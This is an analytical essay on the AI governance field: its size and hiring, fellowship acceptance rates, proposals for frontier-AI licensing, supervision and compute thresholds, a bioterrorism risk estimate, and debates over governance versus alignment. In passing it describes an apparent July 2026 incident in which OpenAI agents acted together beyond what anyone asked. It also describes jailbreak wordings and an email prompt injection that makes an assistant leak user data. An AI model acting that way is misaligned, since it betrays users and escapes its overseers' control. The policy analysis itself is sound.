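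Some institutes certainly grew. GovAI, which McAleese lists at 40, had about half as many staff at the end of 2023. But CSET was already about its present size in 2022, so its 20 FTEs alone would have been a fifth of the field by the first count. It's much more likely that the first count missed a lot of people.

The other 20 organisations began this kind of work in 2023 or later and have 195 FTEs. They account for half of the apparent increase, and this half is real growth if McAleese's guesses are about right. Much of it came from governments. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has 50 of the 195 FTEs, Britain's AI Security Institute has 25 and its American counterpart has 10.

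If the older organisations had not grown, the non-technical field would have gone from 294 to 489 FTEs, or about 18 per cent a year. The true rate is higher because some of them did grow. McAleese's own trend line gives about 30 per cent a year, which is far more believable than 71 per cent. The same check on his technical list raises the 2022 figure from 300 to about 400 and lowers the growth rate from 26 per cent to about 15 per cent. The incomplete first count of governance work therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between the two headline rates.

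McAleese also found that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300. This suggests that the field grew, but researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase may come from people who already did related work, such as a law professor who had studied algorithms for ten years.

Several readers thought the 2025 count was still too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group in Berkeley, said McAleese's count of people at AI safety organisations left out many who do similar work in ordinary university departments. The researcher added that many Chinese groups were missing and that the Berkeley centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for earlier years each time he updated the technical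 count, and suggested that the true number in 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

The omissions in governance are just as serious. The list of 45 leaves out LawAI, IAPS, RAND, the Oxford Martin initiative and Anthropic's policy researchers, and LawAI alone would add more than 20 people. The list includes the AI Now Institute but not Data & Society or Upturn, which do related work. Another version of the list has 49 organisations, but the total rises only to 500.

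Some counts are also too high. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 full-time-equivalent staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI, because the centre also studies ethics and the humanities. Whether the others should be counted depends on the definition of the field, which people have disagreed about since at least 2020.

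The omissions probably outweigh the overcounting, so 500 looks low for non-technical work, though nobody has the data to say by how much. Even twice that number would be small for a technology that more than a billion people use. The AI companies' own safety staff are also few, and Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

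### How people enter the field

Many people start with a short fellowship like GovAI's, which also lets them meet others in the field. Alexandra Jumper, for example, was a lawyer at the US State Department and in private practice before she did LawAI's summer fellowship. She then joined LawAI's staff and helped write a report on how the government could bring in technical experts during a national security crisis involving AI.

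Very few applicants get these places.

| Fellowship | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 or 74 | 0.45% or 0.41% |
| IAPS, 2025 | over 5,600 | 29 | about 0.5% |

GovAI's annual report gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025. The director wrote that 74 people took part, but the training section gives 81 and reports an increase of 125 per cent, which implies 36 fellows the year before. GovAI also described its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25 per cent, which fits 81 better. With either figure, GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applications.

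Applications to GovAI nearly doubled in 2025, but it more than doubled the number of places, so its acceptance rate rose slightly.

These rates don't measure how good the applicants were, or how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work. They also count applications rather than people, and one person might apply to GovAI twice in a year and to IAPS and LawAI as well. The number of people trying to enter the field could therefore be much smaller than the total number of applications.

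Applications may also be easier to write now. LawAI received 638 fellowship applications in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025. Interest in AI law surely grew that year, but probably not enough to explain a ninefold rise. LawAI had also added a winter programme, and chatbots can now draft a decent application in minutes.

About 60 per cent of GovAI's former fellows are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after finishing. Most of the others are studying, holding temporary posts or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. If the same share of the 81 fellows of 2025 find such jobs, that will be about 49 people, equal to about a tenth of a field of perhaps 500.

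GovAI's figure doesn't show how much the fellowship helped. People who beat 200 other applicants may well have found jobs in AI governance without it. A fairer test would be to check how many of the applicants who only just missed a place were working in the field a year later. GovAI has built a database of its former fellows' careers, but for this test it would also need records of the people it turned down.

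People also enter the field through scholar programs and courses. GovAI had 15 Research Scholars in 2025, and 16 people finished its 12-week, part-time policy course, which suits people who can't leave a job. Two former LawAI scholars joined the European AI Office that year, and two more accepted posts there for 2026.

Thousands of people want to enter the field, yet institutes still have trouble filling some jobs. METR needs people who can already test advanced models, a skill that a politics graduate is unlikely to learn in a three-month fellowship. GovAI also reports a shortage of people to manage programmes, run operations and talk to the press. In 2026 it added a fellowship track for people with experience of this work in other fields.

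## What did the new institutions propose?

The new institutions' most detailed proposals concerned the few companies that build frontier AI. Researchers at GovAI and elsewhere wanted governments to set safety standards for these companies and to use computing chips to identify which developers had to meet them. They also tried to estimate from a model's test results how much harm it might cause. From 2025, GovAI's researchers gave more attention to jobs and economic policy.

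### Rules for frontier developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) that AI companies' own promises would not protect the public well enough and that governments would have to intervene. Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations.

They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of their proposals apply before anyone has tested the model, and some before anyone has trained it. The definition excludes a program built only to find toxic chemicals. Its developer knows what it is for, so other laws can deal with it more easily.

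The paper describes three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate. One, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that nobody can reliably predict or discover everything a model can do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers disagree about how much of this suddenness comes from the tests' scoring methods. Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for example, that language models solve more problems when asked to think step by step.

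The "deployment safety problem" is that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the attacker the user's private data.

The "proliferation problem" is that a model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week people had posted them on public websites.

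These problems make each other worse. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. Six months later, a user connects the model to other software and discovers that it can break into bank networks. The developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A banking regulator can make banks use AI carefully, but it has no power over a criminal running the model on a rented server.

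Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for developing models as well as for using them. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups would write safety standards together and revise them often. Developers would have to tell a regulator what they were building, and the law would protect employees who revealed dangers. To enforce the standards, a government could start with voluntary certificates, then let an authority fine companies, and eventually require licences.

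The standards they suggested would require developers to look for dangerous abilities, let outside experts test the model, and base release decisions on the results. A developer could freely release a model that posed no severe risk. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. If only some uses were dangerous, it could release the model with safeguards, such as checking customers' identities. A developer that could not make a model safe enough would keep it from the public, protect it from theft and consider deleting it. Developers would also run a shorter assessment every few months after release, because users might have found new abilities.

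A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new medicine. Licences to develop a product are less common, but American law requires a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft, which can crash before they are sold. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023. They thought it would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate.

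### Would this favour large companies?

Licensing could easily help companies that are already ahead, because much of the cost of complying is the same for everyone. If testing, security and paperwork cost $5 million, they add 5 per cent to a $100 million project and 50 per cent to a $10 million one. Large companies can also send more people to the meetings where officials write the standards. Many of the authors were company employees, so readers had reason to be suspicious.

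Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that officials who rely on an industry's expertise may start to favour it, which economists call regulatory capture. Their main answer was to apply the rules only to the few developers who build the most capable models. A start-up that builds a tax adviser on someone else's model would face no new duties, and could be more confident that the model was safe. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, action against companies that abuse their dominance, and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they have regulated.

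Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's main authors, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In the centre's commentary on the paper, the writer expressed a personal view that some form of licensing would probably be necessary, and wanted governments to combine it with competition rules and some form of legal liability for developers.

These measures would protect most small companies, but they offer less to a newcomer that wants to compete directly with OpenAI. The newcomer would need a licence when it had the least money and experience, while OpenAI would already have one. Subsidies could cover the newcomer's costs, but it might still wait months for approval.

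### Supervision

GovAI later looked more closely at how a regulator would operate. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses what the law could require of frontier developers, such as estimating the likelihood and impact of the main risks. A principle might require a developer to protect its models from theft, while a rule might specify who may enter the server room. Compliance with rules is easier to check, but rules become outdated faster. In 2025 a GovAI report on Britain proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI.

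In the same year, Peter Wills of GovAI argued in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision might be the best way to reduce the risks without stifling innovation. Supervisors are officials with the power to demand information and wide discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors, for example, talk regularly to a bank's managers instead of waiting for the bank to break a rule. A law might list 30 abilities that every AI developer has to test for. A supervisor who noticed that a new model had a worrying ability that wasn't on the list could ask for another test the next week, without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

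The same discretion would let a lenient supervisor approve a dangerous model, or a hostile supervisor obstruct a safe one. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability, but argues that they often use it effectively. The 2023 paper's precautions against regulatory capture, such as moving officials between roles and bringing in independent experts, would be especially important here. Supervision also requires officials who understand frontier models well enough to question the engineers who build them, and such people are already scarce.

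### Governing AI through chips

Officials have to identify frontier developers before they can supervise them. CSET's researchers had studied chips mainly as a way to slow China down. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that chips could also help governments monitor domestic developers, direct AI towards useful purposes and enforce rules. The paper's 19 authors included people from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities.

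They gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other things that go into AI.

A large AI supercomputer is easy to detect because it uses as much electricity as a town. Amazon announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips come in units of eight, and each unit uses 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 units need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at once. Algorithms are much harder to contain, as CSET's researchers had noted. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

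Computing power is much easier to measure than the talent of a research team, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run.

Finally, very few companies supply it. When the paper came out, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands made.

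Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on each of these properties. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
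| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Suppose the law requires safety tests for very large models, and a company tries to train one without telling anyone. It rents tens of thousands of chips from a cloud provider for three months. If cloud providers have to report such customers, the regulator learns about the project while it is under way. The regulator can then tell the provider to cut off the company's access until the company submits its test results.

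The paper also describes more drastic measures. Manufacturers could design chips that link up only in small groups, or that a regulator could switch off remotely. Several parties might have to approve the largest training runs, much as more than one person has to authorise the use of some nuclear weapons. The authors disagreed about which of these measures were desirable and called some speculative.

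A government could abuse these powers to pry into companies' secrets or deny chips to its opponents, and hackers might take over a remote off switch. To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues proposed that governments leave consumer chips and small-scale computing alone and use methods that reveal as little private information as possible. Governments would also restrict chip-based controls to dangers where punishing someone afterwards would be too late, and review the controls regularly.

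These guardrails would make honest mistakes less likely. But they would offer little protection against a government that wanted to abuse its powers, because it would also control the guardrails. Reporting rules for cloud providers carry much less of this risk than remote switches, since a report does not let anyone stop a computation.

Technical progress also weakens the approach, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the money and compute developers need each year to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues replied that the most capable models would still need the most compute, so governments could continue to watch the leaders. By the time smaller groups could build equally capable models, society might have used the leaders' models to prepare defences. Tracking chips would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but not prevent it permanently. It would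 also largely miss small specialised models, which can be dangerous too.

### How a training threshold works

The simplest way to use compute in a law is a training threshold, which exempts models trained with less than a set amount of compute. Lawmakers state the amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023 used 10^26, ten times as many, but the Trump administration rescinded the order in 2025.

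A developer can estimate its total with a short formula:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would put it just above.

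Regulators like the compute threshold because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. But a model does not become dangerous merely because it is trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Sastry and colleagues described training compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and they expected tests of actual abilities to allow more precise rules as the science improved.

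A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, GovAI's Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent chance of between 103 and 306. They expected 81 to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, found that the first known model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

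Rules written for a few large companies could soon apply to many smaller developers. A government could raise the threshold, but it would then stop overseeing models as dangerous as those it used to regulate. The choice depends on whether it worries more about what the newest models can do or about how many people can build the older ones.

### Why extra thinking time weakens thresholds

Thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that developers can also improve results by using more compute during inference, when the model answers a question. A model might write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many answers and choose the best.

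Ord suggested as a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. In his example, someone trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then increases its inference compute 10,000-fold, or by four tenfold increases. This is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would still fall below both the European and American thresholds, because its training used only 10^24 FLOP.

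Training the 70-billion-parameter model above took about 10^24.8 FLOP. By Ord's rule, doubling its inference compute would make it perform like a model trained at the EU's threshold. With 100 times as much inference compute, it would perform like a model trained with 10^26.2 FLOP, which is above the American threshold too.

The rule is only approximate. Extra inference helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answer, and many methods stop helping after a certain point. But Ord noted that AI companies were quickly finding ways to use more of it. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

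When Ord wrote, reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Grok-3 shows that at least one company was still scaling up training that year. But his argument does not depend on training runs having stopped growing, because developers can increase training and inference together.

Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. Training compute is fixed before release and is the same for every user. Inference compute varies by user, and someone might use a thousand times the usual amount on one hard problem. A law that counted it would have to regulate what people do with a model as well as the model itself. Ord suggested a lower training threshold for models designed to use a lot of inference, but admitted that this would be more complicated and harder to apply.

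Researchers have proposed several other responses:

- *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends making developers more transparent and looking for new technical bottlenecks that regulators can use.
- Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large AI developers as companies, not particular models or uses.
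- *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't be the whole system. It classifies ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling inference by how close they are to working.

Regulating whole companies looks like the most practical of these proposals for now. A developer could not avoid the rules by keeping a model slightly below a threshold, and small companies would be exempt until they grew large. But this approach could miss a small team that built something dangerous cheaply. Dean Ball now works for OpenAI, which such a law would cover, although he wrote the paper before he entered government.

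Governing chips still makes sense if thresholds become less useful. Running a model for millions of users takes thousands of chips, which officials can look for. But inference is harder to track than training because a company can spread it over many smaller data centres. One user with a hard problem may also need too few chips for anyone to notice.

### From test results to estimates of harm

Even with thresholds and supervisors, tests are needed to determine how dangerous a model is, and AI companies do most of the testing under their own safety frameworks. In such a framework, a company might promise to release a model only to approved customers if the model can find serious flaws in widely used software.

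In 2024, GovAI researchers examined the case for internal audit teams at AI companies. The next year they criticised frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Most experts in GovAI's survey agreed that several groups should decide which risks are unacceptable.

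A framework can specify that a model has crossed a threshold without estimating how many people might be hurt. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) tried to estimate this number for one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic.

Righetti imagined a future model with two worrying test results. In a randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He asked how much the danger would grow if nobody added safeguards.

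His calculation multiplies six numbers: the number of people with enough money to try, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would cause an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. The table shows his central estimates for the first four, before and after the AI model arrives, with the resulting number of attempts by people able to succeed.

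| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

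Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals make sense only if it is the share who would get through. His summary also gives 33 per cent where the main text gives 26.

The three groups together make about 0.008 capable attempts a year before the AI model and 0.057 after it. Righetti assumed that one in five of these attempts would cause an epidemic, which he defined as at least 10,000 deaths. The yearly chance of an epidemic therefore rises from about 0.16 to 1.1 per cent. His published figures, 0.15 and about 1.0 per cent, differ slightly because he ran 100,000 simulations, each with different inputs from his ranges, and reported the middle result.

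He estimated that an epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people. In his simulations, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are averages over possible outcomes, so in nearly every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year millions might. At $8.75 million per life, a value that American disaster officials use, the 12,000 additional deaths come to about $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion.

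### How far to trust the numbers

Righetti's ranges are very wide. He was 90 per cent confident that the yearly chance of an epidemic after the AI model's arrival would be between 0.15 and 12.75 per cent, and that expected deaths would be between about 1,200 and 305,000. The lowest chance in that range is no higher than his central estimate for today.

The figure of 14,000 is also a median, which is lower than the average when a few results are very large. In the worst 5 per cent of simulations, expected deaths exceed 305,000 a year, which alone adds more than 15,000 to the average. Someone who takes the ranges seriously should therefore worry more than someone who looks only at the headline figure.

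The results also depend heavily on assumptions that the imagined trial would not test. Righetti assumed that people other than biology PhDs would be twice as willing to try if AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the same arithmetic gives a yearly chance of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. He also assumed that the AI model would help people outside the group in the trial. When he increased only the science graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000.

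Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates. As a group, they put the rise in the yearly chance at 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and the rise in expected deaths at 2,000 to 8,000. The experts alone expected deaths to rise by 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000, whereas Righetti estimated a rise of 12,000. All the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have pulled their estimates towards his.

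The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' concerns that it is hard to measure how much AI helps, because the data are uncertain and people gain practical knowledge in laboratories. Without a reliable estimate of the current danger, nobody can say with confidence how much a new model adds to it.

Righetti agreed that the evidence was poor, but companies must still decide whether to release their models. A calculation like his lets people see which assumption they disagree about, and he put a version online so that readers could change the inputs. This is a good defence of the method, though not of any particular result. Two people who fear such attacks may find that one worries about how many people could carry them out and the other about how many would want to, in which case only the first would learn much from a laboratory trial.

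The estimates can still help with decisions. An increase of 12,000 expected deaths would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework, which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Righetti concluded that such an increase would justify specific safeguards but not an overreaction, since other threats to public health kill far more people. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and removed even a tenth of the added risk would be worth the money on both his central estimate and the experts' much lower one.

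### Jobs, economic policy and automated research

Economics became a larger part of GovAI's work in 2025. Its researchers and their colleagues estimated what share of tasks in American companies are "exposed" to language models, meaning that a model could make them considerably faster. On average, 17 per cent of a company's tasks are exposed to a language model on its own, rising to 47 per cent if companies build models into some of the software their workers already use. Much of the effect on work may therefore come after companies have adapted their software, which could take years.

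Exposure is an estimate of what AI could do, so another team ran a randomised trial of people using it for legal work. AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks. This is strong evidence that the tools helped with those tasks, but not of what will happen to lawyers' jobs. A firm whose lawyers work twice as fast could take on more clients or hire fewer graduates. Governments need better statistics to find out which is happening, and GovAI's researchers advised the US Department of Labor on how to collect them.

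They also examined why American companies wanted to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. They compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre there and in the United States and found similar totals. The data were sparse, and the comparison left out how long a large centre might wait for a grid connection. But if the estimate is about right, companies must have reasons other than cost for going there, and an official negotiating over chip exports would want to know what they are.

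Economic research is less distinctive than the earlier proposals because universities and central banks also study productivity and jobs. Its advantage for an institute like GovAI is that ministers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe still care about unemployment.

The automation of AI research drew more attention in 2026, when CSET reported on its workshop and the Anthropic Institute planned to measure the trend. Ord had described one way this automation might work. A developer gives a model a long time to compute its answers, trains a new model to produce the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within 72 hours of starting, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

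When Ord wrote, nobody knew whether the method would work as well for general-purpose models as it had for Go, which has clear rules and an obvious winner. If it did, a company could make its models far more capable without releasing any of them. Ord noted that the EU's requirements apply only when a company deploys a model, so officials might not find out. He therefore thought it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their best internal models can do and what they plan to build next.

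## Why study governance rather than work only on technical alignment?

Many governance researchers fear the same disasters as alignment researchers, so they have to explain why they don't work on alignment instead. If a future AI system might escape human control, studying regulators can seem less direct than making the system controllable. Dafoe answered this objection in *AI Governance* (2020), while he was still running GovAI. He wrote mainly for longtermists, many of whom saw AI risk as the problem of controlling a single, extremely intelligent machine.

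### Three pictures of advanced AI

In what Dafoe called the superintelligence perspective, one or a few AI systems become far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, perhaps very quickly, and people lose control of them. Under this perspective, the priority is to work on alignment and with the few groups likely to build such systems, so that those groups have safety expertise and a careful culture when they do.

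He thought two other scenarios also deserved attention. One is an ecology of many AI systems, some acting like independent agents and others more like services or companies. The economist Robin Hanson has described such a world, in which machine workers push biological humans out of the economy without taking over on any single day.

The other view, which most economists would recognise, is that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. It can be dangerous without being superintelligent. Better software for analysing data from undersea sensors, for instance, might let one country find another's nuclear submarines. The second country would then have reason to fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, and to launch them sooner in a crisis. Aligning the software would not help, because it already does what the first country's navy wants.

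Some of these dangers would make other disasters more likely without killing everyone directly. Dafoe compared them to smoking, because a campaign against cigarettes can save more people from cancer than the same money spent on chemotherapy. A war between great powers, or a collapse of trust within democracies, could leave nobody able to manage a dangerous AI system competently.

Dafoe argued that the field should spread its efforts because nobody knew which picture was right, though he gave no probabilities. Someone confident in the superintelligence picture has less reason to agree, but even they would want to know what governments and companies will be like when superintelligence arrives. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had elements of both pictures. A large group of OpenAI's agents acted together, much like an ecology, but they did something nobody had asked for, which alignment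 researchers had warned about.

### How competition can defeat a safety method

People often divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system badly, and accidents, where a system does harm that its developers could have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, someone kinder, more careful or more skilled could have averted the harm. Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from competition, incentives or institutions. His example was the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, fast-moving tank warfare and climate change. It is hard to name anyone who could have prevented these by behaving better.

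Allan Dafoe's talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, given when he was GovAI's director, lists eight sources of structural risk, including unclear responsibility, irreversible steps, and harms spread so thinly that no one has much reason to act. The last, competitive incentives, matters most for alignment because competition can stop companies from using a safety method that works.

Suppose two companies are racing to release a model, and the first will earn $100 billion. A reliable safety method takes three months to apply. If both companies use it, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one uses it, that company has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A model released without it has a 4 per cent chance of causing an accident that wipes out the winner's earnings and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Under these invented figures, one company's expected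 earnings are as follows:

| | Rival uses the method | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the method | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Company skips it | $86.4 billion | $48 billion |

Each company earns more by skipping the method, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and expect $48 billion each. If both had used it, they could have had $50 billion each. The rest of the world faces an expected loss of $400 billion that appears in neither company's accounts. The alignment research in this example succeeded, but it hasn't helped because neither company uses the method.

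Competition can also encourage safety. Carmakers advertise it because some buyers will pay for it. When a reader of the essay raised this objection, Dafoe replied that he meant only the safety measures that don't also help companies win. He added that the pressure to sacrifice these is greatest when rivals are close, and weak when one is so far ahead that it loses nothing by delaying.

He also thought competition could wear away other things people value, such as privacy or equality, in the same way.

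### When the two kinds of work replace or help each other

The example also shows what Dafoe meant when he wrote that safety research and governance are sometimes substitutes. If alignment researchers made the method so quick that a company using it alone still won 49 per cent of the time, both companies would use it without being told to. Each would expect more by being careful than by being careless: $50 billion rather than $48.96 billion if its rival was careful, and $49 billion rather than $48 billion if its rival wasn't. If a government could make both companies use the slow method, a quicker one would be less urgent.

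Technical alignment and governance work sometimes make each other more useful. If engineers find a way to check whether a company has used an alignment method, a rule requiring that method becomes enforceable, and two rival governments might trust each other enough to agree on one.

In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe linked the problem of controlling AI to the older problem of controlling powerful organisations such as companies, armies and political parties. Societies have always struggled with the older problem, and their solutions sometimes fail, as when generals seize power. An AI system that faithfully obeys such an organisation makes the organisation harder to control. He expected the two problems to become harder to separate as AI gives some organisations more power.

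### Does most of the value lie outside the written work?

Dafoe also guessed in his essay that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than its written answers. The other benefits include researchers who understand the subject better, advisers whom officials trust, contacts between fields, and junior people who have learned the work. He thought written results mattered more in technical safety research, but still made up less than half of its value.

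His main evidence was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have predicted, such as spying, disputes among allies and the personalities of a few officials. A plan written ten years earlier would have been useless, but the negotiators would have benefited greatly from people they trusted who had spent those ten years thinking about the problem.

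Nobody has measured the 80 per cent, and it would be hard to measure because the same work produces both the paper and the expert. Saif Khan co-wrote CSET's 2020 report on AI chips and later worked on export controls in the White House. If the report helped to shape the controls, officials may have drawn on its arguments or on Khan's expertise, which he could hardly have gained without doing the research.

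The estimate was also convenient for Dafoe, who ran an institute that trained people. A director can excuse weak papers by saying the real product is the researchers. Dafoe partly guarded against this by arguing that institutes should still aim for excellent papers, much as governments award science grants based on the quality of the research while also hoping for trained scientists and new businesses. GovAI counts how many of its former fellows stay in the field, but that doesn't measure whether they helped anyone make a better decision.

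The figure is probably too high for much of the work now. Dafoe wrote in a footnote that written answers become more valuable as problems grow urgent and specific. In 2020 few officials were waiting for a paper on frontier AI. By 2026 regulators had laws to enforce, and an official who must decide what counts as an adequate audit needs a good written standard. A more modest claim still holds, that training people was worth more than publishing when the field was very small and there was no decision yet to be made.

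### The case for putting alignment first

Governance can't make an unsafe system safe. A law might require developers to prove that a superintelligent system will stay under control, but if nobody knows how to build one that will, the law is a ban. Such a ban can be lifted safely only once somebody has solved alignment. On this view, governance is useful because it gives researchers time to do that.

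Technical results also spread more easily than rules. Developers anywhere can use a published method the next day, without a treaty or inspectors. A rule has to hold in every country where someone might build the system, and governments may get it wrong. Muehlhauser worries that tighter regulation might let less careful countries take the lead. That worry applies to many policies, but it is harder to see how understanding AI systems better could backfire.

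Technical alignment work can backfire. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models better at following instructions, and it was one of the techniques that made ChatGPT possible. By making AI more useful, this better control also gave companies more reason to race to develop it.

Supporters of alignment research also argue that it is too early to give up on it. One commenter on a strategy document by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley guessed that only ten to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared alignment to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they could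 not abandon the idea of absolute rest, and progress came suddenly once Einstein did. The commenter thought alignment might also advance suddenly, perhaps within ten years, and worried that people were moving into policy instead of looking for new ideas.

A more practical version of the case assumes that governments will fail to stop the race. Alexander (2026) compares two strategies in *Against SURA*. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If the world can't agree to that, Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasts. They would "burn the lead" by using their most advanced models for alignment research, then release a superintelligent system, hopefully an aligned one, just before their rivals could. Alexander prefers Plan A and calls Plan C dangerous, but thinks someone has to be ready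 to carry out Plan C.

Plan C shows how much the case for putting alignment first depends on governance. Researchers have only as long as the lead lasts, whether that is six months or two. The companies must also keep their agreement to pause while each suspects the other of cheating. Even if governance only gives alignment researchers more time, that may be what they lack most.

The argument that governance only gives technical researchers more time is also weaker for risks that don't involve superintelligence. An aligned model can still help a burglar or find a rival country's submarines. Rules and institutions are part of the solution to these dangers, no matter how much time researchers have.

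### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, so its decision to prioritise other work carried some weight. It had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He decided that assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents from 2013, and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 its leaders wrote that this programme had largely failed.

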